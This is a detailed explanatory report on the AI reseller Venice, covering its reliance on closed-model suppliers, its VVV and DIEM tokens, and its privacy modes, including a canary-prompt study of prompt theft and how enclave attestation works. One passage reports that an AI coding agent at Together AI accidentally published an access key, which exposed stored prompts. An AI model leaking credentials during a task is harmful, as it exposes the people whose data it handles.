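A data centre can raise Venice's margin only on open-weight models, because Venice will still have to pay Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to use theirs. Venice also competes with these suppliers. Proudman told SiliconANGLE that he wants the Venice app on people's phones alongside ChatGPT and Claude.

These suppliers can raise prices, retire models or change their resale terms. If resellers had to identify their customers, Venice would have to give up its customers' anonymity or drop the models.

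A government can also force a supplier to cut off access. In June 2026 people outside the United States temporarily lost access to two Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5. According to Archetype, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to shut off access to Fable 5. Archetype's account is not neutral, because it was using the episode to promote its investment in Venice. It argued that the government wanted to stop people from thinking certain thoughts, but offered no evidence of that motive. Venice's December price list includes Fable 5 and two newer versions.

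A restriction on foreigners is hard to apply to Venice's customers, because Anthropic cannot tell which of their anonymous requests come from abroad. Venice could block foreign internet addresses, but customers can easily disguise theirs. A supplier that wanted to be certain of complying might cut off Venice altogether.

Open-weight models protect Venice from this to some extent. Once Venice has a copy of Kimi or DeepSeek, the model's maker cannot switch it off remotely, although a government could still forbid Venice to offer it. But some customers pay Venice because they can use Claude and GPT in the same app, and they could leave if those models disappeared. Venice has not published what share of its revenue comes from closed models, so outsiders cannot tell how much it would lose.

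## The VVV and DIEM crypto tokens

Venice has two crypto tokens, VVV and DIEM. The investors received VVV, which is also the one most people trade. DIEM is used to pay for the API, and people can create it only by first locking up VVV. Both tokens are on the Base blockchain, so their owners can sell or transfer them without Venice's permission, but DIEM is useful only as long as Venice accepts it.

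### From VVV to API credit

A user first buys VVV on an exchange and stakes it by depositing it in a blockchain program, receiving sVVV in return. Venice regularly issues new VVV and gives all of it to stakers, according to *How does VVV staking yield work?*, a page in Venice's help centre. In early December 2026, users had staked $781 million of VVV, or about 33 million tokens, according to DefiLlama, which tracks crypto projects. If Venice issues 2 million VVV a year, stakers earn an average of about 6% a year in VVV.

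The user can then lock some sVVV to create, or "mint", DIEM. Staking that DIEM gives the user the API credit. Locked sVVV keeps earning, but at 80% of the normal rate.

Each staked DIEM gives $1 of API credit every day, according to Venice's documentation. Credit not spent by midnight UTC is lost, but the right to another dollar the next day never expires. An account needs at least 0.1 staked DIEM, so the smallest allowance is 10 cents a day. Press accounts are less clear about the amount. The Block described a DIEM as $1 of API credit that never expires, which could mean a single dollar.

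Unstaking DIEM takes a day. To recover the VVV used to mint it, the user must destroy as much DIEM as they minted and then wait another seven days.

Venice used to divide its API capacity among VVV stakers in proportion to their stakes, so each staker's share shrank when others joined. In August 2025, DIEM replaced this with a fixed amount of capacity. Some later accounts, including Forster and Koh's, still describe the old arrangement.

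### How much VVV it takes to mint a DIEM

The amount of sVVV needed for one DIEM rises with the number of DIEM in existence. At launch the base rate was 90 sVVV and the target supply was 38,000 DIEM, according to Jack, in *What is the Mint Rate and where can I check it?* This formula reproduces the published rates:

sVVV per DIEM = 90 × e^(2 × (S ÷ T)³)

S is the number of DIEM in existence and T is Venice's target. The table's April figures come from Own Your Mind's *DIEM* and the August ones from its *Minting DIEM is about to get cheaper* (2026). Own Your Mind covers decentralised AI and discloses that it owns VVV.

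| Date | DIEM in existence | Target | Published rate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (launch) | 10,000 | 38,000 | 93.34 | 93.34 |
| April 2026 | 38,182 | 38,000 | about 685 | 684 |
| Early August 2026 | about 36,800 | 38,500 | about 518 | 516 |
| Autumn 2026 | 36,838 | 40,000 | | 429 |

The last row assumes that Venice raised the target to 40,000 by mid-September, as planned. The supply figure comes from Coinbase's *About Diem*.

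Minting costs rise so steeply near the target that few people mint beyond it, which limits how much API use Venice has to give away. If holders staked all of the roughly 37,000 DIEM, Venice would owe $37,000 of credit a day, or $13.5 million a year, about a fifth of the $70 million run-rate revenue it reported in July. Venice's actual cost would be lower, since its list prices normally include some profit and users waste some of the credit.

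### Is a DIEM worth buying?

DIEM cost $1,738.40 on 9 November 2026, according to FXEmpire's *Diem (DIEM)*. A developer who bought one at that price and used its full dollar of API credit every day would recover the price after 1,738 days, or about four years and nine months. A developer who used it only on weekdays would need six years and eight months.

At Venice's December prices, a dollar buys about 140 short requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro or about 36 to Claude Fable 5.2, assuming each request uses 1,000 model tokens of input and 500 of output. Even a small business could use that much, but an individual who chats a few times a day would waste most of it.

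The developer still owns the DIEM and can sell it. After a year of full use, they would have received $365 of credit, so they would lose money only if they sold it for less than about $1,373, a 21% drop in price. This ignores the interest they could have earned elsewhere.

A 21% annual return would be extraordinary for a safe asset. Buyers evidently doubt that Venice will keep providing the credit for decades, or that they can use a dollar's worth every day. The price is also a risk. DIEM reached a record $2,555.65 on 9 September. Two months later, anyone who had bought one at that price had a paper loss of $817 and had received at most $61 of credit.

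Venice also decides what a dollar of credit buys. If it raised its markup on every model, each DIEM would pay for less. Falling AI prices benefit holders, because the same dollar then buys more answers. If Venice closed, people could still trade DIEM on Base, but there would be no API to spend it on.

DIEM holders earn little by selling their unused credit. A service called DIEM Relay pools holders' DIEM, sells the API use and passes on 90% of the proceeds. DefiLlama recorded sales of $3,305 over 30 days, on deposits averaging roughly $600,000. At the November price, those deposits equal about 345 DIEM, which would have produced about $10,000 of credit in that time. The service earned about a third of the credit's face value, either because it sold at a discount or because it could not sell everything. Depositors earned about 6% a year, compared with 21% for someone who uses the whole allowance.

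### Why anyone mints

Minting a DIEM ties up much more money than buying one. Forster and Koh found in August that it took $6,283 of VVV to mint one DIEM, when the market price was $1,362. By early November, with VVV at about $21, the 429 sVVV required by the formula was worth about $9,000, more than five times the price of a DIEM.

Minting makes more sense for someone who already owns VVV and intends to keep it. They can mint DIEM, sell it for cash and still earn most of their staking rewards. But they have to buy the DIEM back before they can recover their VVV, and DIEM's price may have risen sharply. According to Coinbase, one DIEM sold for about $119 in autumn 2025 and about $1,650 a year later, so someone who minted and sold at the earlier price would have had to pay nearly 14 times what they received to unlock their VVV. VVV's price had also risen enormously, so unlocking it would probably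 still have been worthwhile.

### Where VVV came from

Venice created 100 million VVV for the launch on 27 January 2025. It set aside 50% to give away, kept 35%, put 10% in a fund for outside projects and used 5% to make trading easier, according to Jack's *What are the tokenomics of the Venice token (VVV)?* Half of the giveaway was for people who used Venice, and the other half was for crypto and AI communities on Base. Recipients had 45 days to claim their share.

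Most of the VVV in the giveaway was never claimed. On 12 March 2025 Venice destroyed 33,539,739 VVV, a third of the original supply. This included tokens Venice had bought back, equal to 1% of the supply, as Jack explains in *Why has the VVV total supply changed since the token generation event?* That leaves about 32.5 million unclaimed VVV, or 65% of the giveaway. DefiLlama's *Venice Token* counts all the destroyed tokens as unclaimed and puts their value at the time at roughly $100 million.

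Venice gave up almost nothing in the burn, because it had already promised nearly all of the burned VVV to other people. The burn also increased every holder's share of the supply, and Venice was the largest holder. The 35 million VVV that Venice kept for itself and its staff rose from 35% of the supply to just over half.

Venice has been adding new VVV ever since, at a falling rate.

| From | New VVV per year |
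|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | 14 million |
| 20 August 2025 | 10 million |
| 23 October 2025 | 8 million |
| 10 February 2026 | 6 million |
| 1 May 2026 | 5 million |
| 1 June 2026 | 4 million |
| 1 July 2026 | 3 million |
| 1 October 2026 (scheduled) | 2 million |

The total supply of VVV was 81.3 million tokens in early December. The supply has no upper limit, and Venice can change the issuance rate at any time. Own Your Mind points out that no mechanism on the blockchain delays a change to issuance or to the DIEM target.

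Staff also receive existing VVV. DefiLlama's *Venice (VVV) Token Unlocks* lists about 71,920 a week going to the team. That is 3.7 million a year, more than Venice now issues to stakers. The team received 2.5 million at launch, and the remaining 7.5 million would take two years to release at this rate, so the releases should end in late January 2027, about five months before the investors' VVV starts to unlock.

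### Do the burns outweigh the new VVV?

Since late 2025, Venice has spent part of its revenue on buying VVV on the market and destroying it. It spends $2, $5 or $10 for each new subscription, depending on the plan. Since 17 July 2026, it has also spent 5% of what customers pay for API credit. Venice adds a discretionary amount, which made up 68% of the spending in the second quarter of 2026 and 48% in the third, according to DefiLlama's *Venice Token (VVV) Price*.

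The spending has grown from $64,000 in December 2025 to $240,000 in June 2026, $448,000 in July and $1.18 million in November. The July figure was almost 8% of monthly revenue at the rate Venice reported when it announced the round.

To compare burns with issuance, we can convert the dollars spent into VVV. At an average price of $22, November's spending would have bought about 54,000 VVV. Issuance that month is less certain, because the cut to 2 million VVV a year was due in October, but DefiLlama still listed 3 million as the current rate late that October. The table lists a summer forecast from *VVV Inflation Analysis · June 2026 · Supply growing, projected to keep growing* (MrNasdog, 2026), followed by figures for both rates.

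| Period | VVV issued | VVV burned | Burned as a share of issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days from 20 June (forecast) | 780,000 | 50,000 | 6% |
| November, at 2 million a year | 164,000 | 54,000 | 33% |
| November, at 3 million a year | 247,000 | 54,000 | 22% |

Venice still issues more VVV than it burns, though the gap is narrowing. By late October it had bought and burned about 381,000 VVV, not counting the large burn in March 2025. Its schedule implies that it issued about 4.5 million VVV from the start of December 2025 to late October.

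A higher price makes it harder for Venice to offset issuance, because each dollar it spends destroys less VVV. At $22, offsetting issuance of 2 million VVV a year would take about $3.6 million a month, three times what Venice spent in November. At $7, November's spending would have been enough. Venice could also close the gap by cutting issuance to about 650,000 VVV a year, but the average staking return would then drop from 6% to 2%.

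### VVV's price since launch

VVV's total value passed $1 billion within two hours of its launch, which implies a price above $10 per token. This total is the market price multiplied by all 100 million VVV, most of which had not yet reached anyone outside Venice.

| Date | Price of one VVV |
|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | above $10 |
| 1 December 2025 | $0.92 (record low) |
| 1 July 2026 | $13.80 |
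| 21 September 2026 | $34.53 (record high) |
| 3 December 2026 | $21.32 |

Someone who bought VVV at $10 on its first day had lost more than 90% by December 2025. The price then rose to 37 times its December level in less than ten months. On 3 December 2026, it was 38% below its record after falling almost 13% in a day, but it was back above $23 within the week.

Burning explains little of the rise directly. Venice spent about $2.9 million on burns between December 2025 and September 2026, while VVV's market value rose by well over $1 billion. In November it bought an average of about $39,000 of VVV a day, while DefiLlama recorded $28.7 million of trading in a single day in early December. Traders were more likely betting on Venice's growth and on larger burns later. Forster and Koh add that investors who want to bet on rising demand for inference have few other credible, easily traded crypto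 tokens to choose from.

### Shareholders against VVV holders

Shareholders and VVV holders both need Venice to attract customers, but their interests differ over how it uses the revenue. Shareholders own the company and any cash it keeps, while VVV holders benefit when Venice spends that cash to buy and burn VVV, which it has no obligation to do.

Suppose Venice spends $1 million on burning VVV and the token's total market value stays the same. The remaining VVV is then worth $1 million more than it was before. Venice owns about 37% of it, so its holding gains about $370,000 and everyone else's gains about $630,000. Venice's shareholders have paid $1 million in cash for a paper gain of about $370,000. At November's pace, Venice spends about $14 million a year on these burns.

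Dragonfly and the other investors are fairly well protected from this conflict, because they could end up with about 8% of all VVV, close to their stake in the company. Employees who hold both shares and VVV are in a similar position. The conflict most affects people who hold only VVV, including nearly everyone who bought it on an exchange.

In response to VVV holders, Voorhees says that Venice is the largest holder and that neither the company nor its team has sold any VVV. He also says the policy of burning VVV and reducing issuance has not changed. Outsiders cannot easily verify that the team hasn't sold, because a transfer out of an employee's wallet may be a sale or just a move to another wallet.

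His argument has some force. At $23.42, Venice's 30 million VVV were worth about $700 million in early December. If stopping the burns lowered the price by just 2%, the holding would lose about $14 million in value, as much as Venice would save in a year. Venice therefore has good reason to continue the burns as long as it cares about the value of its holding. But much of that value exists only on paper, and a company that urgently needed cash might prefer to save the $14 million.

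If Venice were sold, the buyer would pay the shareholders, and VVV holders would receive nothing from the deal. A buyer who wanted only the customers and the software could end the burns immediately. It could also choose to continue them to protect the value of the VVV it had acquired.

Investors do not seem to discount VVV heavily for this risk. The VVV that DefiLlama counts as circulating was worth $1.16 billion in early December, more than the headline valuation of all Venice's shares in July. This may be partly because the valuation was five months old and ordinary investors cannot buy the shares.

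### Legal status in the United States

The legal status of both VVV and DIEM is unsettled. Yellow's *Diem*, a profile updated in June 2026, reports no enforcement action or settlement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over DIEM, and no widely accepted classification of it as a commodity. A lack of enforcement does not make a token lawful to sell, since the SEC can change its priorities and private buyers can sue.

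Anyone who sells a crypto token as a security must register the sale or qualify for an exemption, as with shares. To decide whether a token is a security, US courts usually apply a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.*, under which people must invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. A developer who buys DIEM to run an app wants a service, so that purchase looks less like a securities purchase. Someone who buys VVV expecting Venice's growth to pay for more burns looks much more like an investor. However, many of the first holders received their VVV for free, and Venice has promised them no share of its profits, which weakens the case that VVV is a security.

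Voorhees has faced this question before, in the 2014 settlement over shares in SatoshiDice. A ruling against VVV or DIEM could force US exchanges to stop listing the token, which would make it harder to sell, and could also affect the daily credit. According to Yellow, the terms of Venice's original giveaway let the company change or cancel its token obligations if it believes legal developments require it.

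## Privacy modes that rest on a promise not to store data

Venice assigns a privacy mode to every model in its catalogue, so customers choose their level of protection when they choose a model. In Anonymous mode, Venice withholds the customer's identity from the company that runs the model. In Private mode, that company has also agreed not to keep the prompt or the answer once the request is finished (zero data retention). Two stronger modes, TEE and E2EE, add special hardware and encryption. Anonymous and Private work only if Venice and the companies that run the models keep their promises.

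### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a woman asks Venice to improve a letter contesting her dismissal. Her browser encrypts the letter with HTTPS, which also protects online banking, and sends it to Venice's proxy, a server that forwards requests. Her internet provider can see that she is connecting to Venice but cannot read the letter.

The proxy decrypts the letter, so Venice's software briefly handles readable text that it could connect to her account and IP address. The proxy then sends the letter, without her Venice identity, over a new encrypted connection to the company that runs the model. That company decrypts the letter because an ordinary model can only work on readable text. The answer comes back through the proxy, and her browser saves the conversation.

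| Where the prompt is | Who can read it | Who knows whose it is | Other data visible there |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | Anyone with access to the device | Anyone with access to the device | Saved chats |
| On the way to Venice | Nobody | Her internet provider knows who is connecting | Time, approximate size |
| Venice's proxy | Venice | Venice, from the account or wallet and IP address | Time, model, length, cost |
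| Model company (Anonymous) | That company, which may keep it | Nobody, unless the prompt gives it away | Time, model, length, Venice as sender |
| Model company (Private) | That company, which has promised not to keep it | Nobody, unless the prompt gives it away | Time, model, length, Venice as sender |
| On the way back | Venice, at the proxy | Venice | Time, length of the answer |

Venice promises not to store or log prompts and answers only for "normal inference", a phrase its privacy page does not define. An older page of Venice's documentation did not include this limit. The change may allow for features such as video generation, where a server usually has to hold the finished file until the customer downloads it.

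The older page also described Venice as forwarding API requests to GPUs at "a collection of decentralized providers". A customer's Private request may therefore go to an unfamiliar company under a contract the customer has not seen.

Models do not retain earlier messages between requests, so a chat app also normally sends the conversation so far with each new message. The tenth request may include the previous nine messages and all the answers. If the woman starts with an open-weight model in Private mode and switches to Claude halfway through, Anthropic will probably receive the earlier part of the conversation too.

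### What Anonymous mode hides

Anonymous mode keeps the woman's account details from Anthropic, but her letter probably has her name at the bottom. It may also include the names of her employer and manager and the date she lost her job. Venice does not claim to remove such details. Programmers often paste in code that contains their company's name. Even without a name, a few facts about someone's job, town and illness can identify them.

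The mode is more useful for prompts that don't reveal who wrote them. If someone asks how a drug interacts with alcohol, Anthropic sees the question and knows that it came through Venice. If the same person asked through a Claude account, Anthropic could connect the question to their email address, payment card and all their other chats.

Using Venice adds another company that could read the prompt. The benefit comes from dividing the information, because Anthropic has the text and Venice knows who sent it. This works as long as Venice keeps no copy of the text and nobody combines the two companies' records.

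### Chats stored on the device

Storing chats on the user's device keeps them out of reach of hackers and court orders aimed at Venice, but it doesn't protect any copies that a model company made when answering the user's prompts.

Chats stored on the device are about as safe as the user's other files. A partner who knows the passcode can read them, and so can an employer with administrative control of a work laptop. Malware and some browser extensions may be able to copy them, and police with a warrant can search the device. Disk encryption protects a laptop stolen while switched off, but does little once the owner has logged in. Someone who shares a computer with the person they are asking about could be safer with chats stored on a company's server.

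### What Venice records about its users

Venice says it may process several kinds of metadata, or data about a request other than its content:

- account or wallet identifiers, and identifiers for API keys
- the time of each request, its ID, the model chosen and the number of model tokens
- billing amounts and how close the customer is to usage limits
- IP address, and browser or device information
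- logs of what people do in the product

Venice's documentation lists authentication, billing, abuse prevention, reliability, analytics and support as the purposes for which the company keeps some data. It does not state how long Venice keeps that data.

Venice needs some of this metadata to operate. It has to count model tokens to charge developers for them, and it has to know which wallet staked DIEM to deduct from the holder's daily credit. But metadata could also reveal that someone used an image model every night at 2 a.m., or that an employee sent very long prompts in the week before joining a competitor.

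Paying in crypto does not necessarily make a customer anonymous. Transactions on Base are public, and if the customer bought the crypto on an exchange that checks identities, investigators can ask the exchange who owns the wallet. A customer could leave fewer traces by using a new wallet, a throwaway email address and a VPN, which hides the user's IP address from the sites they visit, but few people take all these steps to use a chatbot.

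### What a subpoena could reach

A subpoena requires a company to hand over records it already has. In a US criminal investigation, investigators can usually use one to obtain basic customer records such as a name, payment details, connection times and IP addresses. They generally need a court order for more detailed records and a warrant for the content of messages, though exactly how these rules apply to chatbots is not settled.

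If investigators asked Venice about the woman with the letter, it could give them her account details, her IP address and a list of when she used each model, but not the letter itself if it has kept its promise. They would have to look for the letter on her laptop or at the model company.

In Anonymous mode, the model company may well have a copy of the prompt. Investigators who obtained records from both Venice and the model company could try to match the prompt to a user. Suppose Venice sent Anthropic 100 requests in the same second, and Venice's billing record shows that one user's request had 1,312 input tokens and 487 output tokens. Probably only one of the 100 requests in Anthropic's records would have those token counts. This would work only if Venice still had the billing record and Anthropic still had the prompt. In Private mode, the model company should have no prompt to match.

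A US court can also order a company to start collecting metadata and, under stricter conditions, to intercept content. Because prompts pass through Venice's proxy as readable text, Venice could be technically able to copy a customer's prompts after receiving such an order. The court could forbid Venice to tell the customer.

Authorities have ordered other companies to keep data they would not normally have kept. In 2021 the Swiss authorities required Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, to log the IP address of a French climate activist. Proton had advertised that it kept no such logs by default. In May 2025 a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had to keep new conversations until that September. It said the order did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements,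 since it had never stored their data.

The OpenAI case suggests that not storing prompts protects users against demands for old data, but the Proton case shows that it does little for someone the authorities have already decided to watch.

### Two million prompts with bait

Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, has run the best test so far of zero-retention promises. Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on almost two million prompts that the company's researchers sent to AI services between July and November. HD Moore is Dragos's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a well-known hacking toolkit.

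Each prompt contained bait that existed nowhere else, such as a web link, a password or a key to an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account. If anyone opened the link or tried the key, a person or program must have read that prompt. The researchers could then look up which model, route and privacy setting they had used for it.

The researchers also traced the routes that prompts took, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Some requests contained a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. Others contained small errors, and each company along the route added its own wrapping to the error message it passed back. They traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system they could not identify.

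Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, the earliest in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, the attacker stole all of the requests in which the researchers sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to the provider during a few short periods in late October, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The attacker tested some keys within hours and tried to use them to create new accounts. One attacker appears to have broken into two of the providers.

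Some of the stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. If so, the provider could have deleted every prompt on time and the attacker would still have had them all. In the two smaller breaches, the stolen requests included some that the researchers had marked for zero data retention, and Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

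This method detects a theft only if the thief uses the bait. Someone who copied the woman's letter and only read it would go undetected, so three is a minimum. The study also cannot show what share of all prompts leak, because the researchers chose which services to test and filled their prompts with things worth stealing.

### Prompts that leaked without a break-in

Other companies and individuals read prompts without hacking anyone. One online marketplace sends requests to whichever seller offers the model at the lowest price. Some sellers set very low prices, turned on logging and read the prompts they received. The Hacker News describes one seller, on a home connection in France, who took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand to try to log in to a server. A different routing company had been sending some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers. It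 has since told Dragos that it stopped.

A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts that the researchers sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the setting did not prevent this. The lab also opened links in prompts that the researchers sent to US companies that resell its models.

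In one case, the researchers sent a prompt containing a link, and 24 days later somebody posted the link in a workplace chat. People in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos concluded that whoever posted the link was reading a saved copy of the whole prompt, because it had shown the provider only the link's first eight characters. A log that contained only the links would also explain how that person had the full link.

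MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, described such a log on 24 November. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the company's security system had extracted links from some requests, stored them and automatically opened some, including links from zero-retention requests. MiniMax said it had turned the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded links. It found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. Its account resembles what Dragos found, but Dragos has not confirmed that MiniMax is the lab.

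Two other companies' admissions show how differently prompts can escape. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarised both:

- At Together AI, an AI coding agent accidentally published an access key to a private store of sample prompts. Someone downloaded the samples and searched them for passwords. Most came from four days in June and July.
- At Novita, a routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service, when customers expected them to go elsewhere. Novita warned that others might have read or stored them.

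Zero retention would have prevented the theft at Together, because there would have been no samples to download. Together has since made it the default for new accounts. At Novita, zero retention would have helped only if MiniMax had also kept nothing.

### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter, which passes requests to more than 80 inference providers, responded on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's version of one model. The researchers had flagged some of these providers, and OpenRouter added other endpoints as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It notified potentially affected customers and said the tests had found no breach of its own systems.

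OpenRouter has not named the three providers it removed. Miller (2026) says in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, citing a post on X. Phala is one of the two firms that run Venice's encrypted modes. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the removed providers are the three that attackers broke into.

Until November, OpenRouter had evidently been giving zero-retention status to companies that did not deserve it. It now plans to run tests like Moore's regularly, check whether providers forward requests to third parties, and demand evidence before it restores an endpoint's status. In *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, the developer Rašić (2026) called the zero-retention setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule". He blamed providers that broke their promises and said there had been no security breach.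 His explanation fits the marketplace sellers, but Dragos also found real break-ins, where providers may have kept their promise not to store prompts and still lost them to intruders.

### Was Venice tested?

The published accounts do not show whether the researchers sent any prompts to Venice. Dragos did not name any of the breached providers, and The Hacker News and the other outlets that covered the study in detail do not report a leak at Venice. Some of the two million prompts could have reached Venice through OpenRouter, which sends it a lot of traffic.

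OpenRouter links to incident notices from Novita, Phala and Together, but none from Venice. This is only weak evidence that Venice was not affected, because OpenRouter says some affected providers have not published anything. It also did not list the 125 endpoints, so outsiders cannot tell whether any belonged to Venice.

The study is relevant to Venice either way, because Venice, like OpenRouter, takes requests from customers and passes many of them to other companies. A developer who reaches an open-weight model on Venice through OpenRouter may be relying on three companies: OpenRouter, Venice and the owner of the GPUs. McDaniel (2026) points out in *Dragos Canary Study* that a privacy setting binds only the first company that receives the request. Each later company is bound by its agreement with the one before it. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software that keeps passwords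 out of prompts, but Dragos makes the same point.

### What a contract can guarantee

A zero-retention contract gives a host good reasons to delete prompts. If Venice discovers that a host has kept them, it can end the contract, sue and move its traffic elsewhere. An honest host will also set up its systems to comply, which leaves less data for a thief to find later. The theft of samples at Together shows that this protection is worth having.

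But someone has to discover the breach first, and a host that secretly keeps a copy of a prompt returns the same answer as one that deletes it. Venice could hire auditors, but they see only the systems they are shown. It could also send bait prompts, which would reveal a copy only if someone used the information in them. Customers are in a weaker position than Venice because they are usually not parties to its contracts with hosts and may not know which host received their prompt.

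Contracts also bind only the people who sign them, so they don't restrain a thief, and a court can override them. Zero retention can make a theft harder to deal with. If Venice and its host have both deleted the prompts, neither can tell a customer what the thief took. They could only use the metadata to work out who sent a request while the thief had access.

Dragos advises people to buy directly from the company that runs the model, since each additional company could also leak the prompt. This is an argument against Venice for customers who mainly worry about hackers, but those who mainly worry about Anthropic or OpenAI building a file on them have a reason to accept the extra risk. For open-weight models, Private mode is the better choice of the two because it hides the customer's identity and also commits the host to deleting the prompt.

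The woman with the letter can protect herself further by replacing her name and her employer's with invented ones before she sends it. This works even if every company that handles the letter breaks its promise. She could also run a model on her own computer, so that the letter never leaves it. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, as much as 38 years of Venice's Pro plan, though smaller models run on an ordinary laptop.

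## Privacy modes that rest on encrypted hardware

Venice's two strongest modes, TEE and E2EE, let customers check part of what they would otherwise have to trust the host to do. Both run the model in an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its memory. Venice added both modes in March 2026 for 11 open-weight models, which NEAR AI Cloud and Phala Network operate, according to Venice's *Change Log* (2026). A co-founder of the NEAR blockchain started NEAR AI, and Phala runs enclaves on a network of machines with different owners.

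In TEE mode, the woman's letter about her dismissal still passes through Venice's proxy as readable text, but the host cannot read it. In E2EE (end-to-end encrypted) mode, her device encrypts the letter before sending it, so Venice relays text it cannot read. The table shows how the modes should work if nothing goes wrong.

| | Private | TEE | E2EE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Venice read the prompt? | Yes | Yes | No |
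| Can the host read it? | Yes | No | No |
| What stops the host from keeping a copy? | A contract | The hardware and the code in the enclave | The hardware and the code in the enclave |
| What can the customer check? | Nothing | Which code the enclave runs | Which code it runs, and that the encryption key belongs to it |

Venice's partners were less careful about the difference between the TEE and E2EE modes. Phala (2026) announced that Venice could not see prompts in either mode, and NEAR AI (2026) made the same claim without separating the two. But according to Venice's technical guide for developers, *TEE & E2EE Models*, a TEE request reaches Venice "as plaintext, the same as a request to any other model". NEAR AI also announced image models, whereas the guide limits both modes to text.

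### How an enclave works

Browsers encrypt data sent over the internet, and laptops can encrypt their disks, but an ordinary program needs readable data in memory while it works. In a data centre, that program usually runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. A program called the hypervisor divides the memory among the virtual machines and can normally read all of it. Whoever controls the hypervisor can therefore copy a prompt while the model is answering it.

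Intel's TDX, a feature of its server processors, prevents this by encrypting everything that a protected virtual machine writes to memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the keys stay in the processor and that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have them. The processor decrypts the data only when a calculation requires it, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled bytes. AMD's processors have a similar feature, SEV-SNP.

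Large models need GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the widely used H100, were the first sold with a confidential mode. This mode needs an enclave on the main processor to send work to the GPU, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100. The GPU also checks its own firmware when it starts and does not load versions that fail.

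The prompt then has to pass between the two chips. The GPU cannot read the memory that TDX has encrypted, so the protected virtual machine encrypts the data again with a key it shares with the GPU. It puts the result in a staging area in ordinary memory, and the GPU copies it from there and decrypts it. The hypervisor can access the staging area but cannot read the encrypted data in it. The answer comes back the same way.

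Sources disagree about whether all data on the H100 is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that neither the chip's memory nor the direct link between H100s is encrypted, so programs that need protection must send traffic between the chips through the main processor. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes all data on the H100 as encrypted. The disagreement matters most when an attacker can physically open the machine, because confidential mode separately blocks the host's software from reading the GPU's memory. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for both the memory and the link.

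Customers still have to trust the chip makers. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, who built a prototype enclave chat service at Stanford University, state that their design requires trust in Nvidia, AMD and the firmware both companies write. Nvidia publishes few details of how its confidential mode works, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* argues that this makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the mode can withstand attacks.

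### What attestation proves

Encrypted memory does not protect users' prompts if the program inside the enclave sends copies to the program's owner. Users also need to know which program is running, and attestation is meant to let them check.

When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint, called a hash, of the software it loads. Even a tiny change to the software produces a completely different hash. For example, SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a hexadecimal number that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3.

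The processor then signs a certificate containing the fingerprint. Its signing key traces back to Intel, so the host cannot forge the certificate without stealing a key or breaking the hardware. The GPU signs a separate report with a key that traces back to Nvidia.

The woman's device then needs a reference value to compare with the fingerprint. If the company that wrote the enclave's software publishes the source code, anyone can read it, build it and calculate the expected fingerprint. Miller describes auditors doing this with private inference services. A match means that the enclave loaded the published code. Without published code, the fingerprint can show only whether the program has changed since the last check.

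A host could still fool a customer with an old certificate. Suppose that on Monday it runs software that keeps prompts private, and it saves the certificate, which has a genuine Intel signature. On Tuesday it installs a version that copies prompts, but shows customers Monday's certificate. To prevent this, the customer's device sends a random 32-byte number with its request for a certificate, and the hardware has to include that number in what it signs. Monday's certificate contains a different number, and with about 10^77 possibilities, the host cannot have prepared a certificate with the right one in advance.

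The certificate also shows whether the enclave is in debug mode, which lets an operator see the data inside. Her device should reject any enclave in that mode.

When a program asks Venice for an attestation, the reply includes a "verified" field that reports the result of Venice's own check. A customer who relies on this field is trusting Venice, the company that E2EE is supposed to prevent from reading prompts. Venice's guide tells developers not to rely on the field alone and to examine Intel's certificate themselves. But the guide's complete sample program checks only that field and the random number before it encrypts the prompt.

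An independent developer has written a program that checks more, including whether the enclave is in debug mode. But according to *Venice E2EE OpenAI Proxy* on docs.rs, the program lacks the full tools for verifying Intel's and Nvidia's signatures, and its supplied settings do not require either check. Customers can verify an enclave properly, but most won't do that much work to chat with a model.

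Even a perfect check shows only which code the enclave loaded, and published code can contain mistakes. Phala therefore overstates what the certificate proves when it says "the environment is secure". In November 2026 an intruder exploited a software flaw on a NEAR AI server and could have watched requests in confidential mode, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026).

### An E2EE request, step by step

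Suppose the woman now sends her letter in E2EE mode. Venice's guide describes the following exchange:

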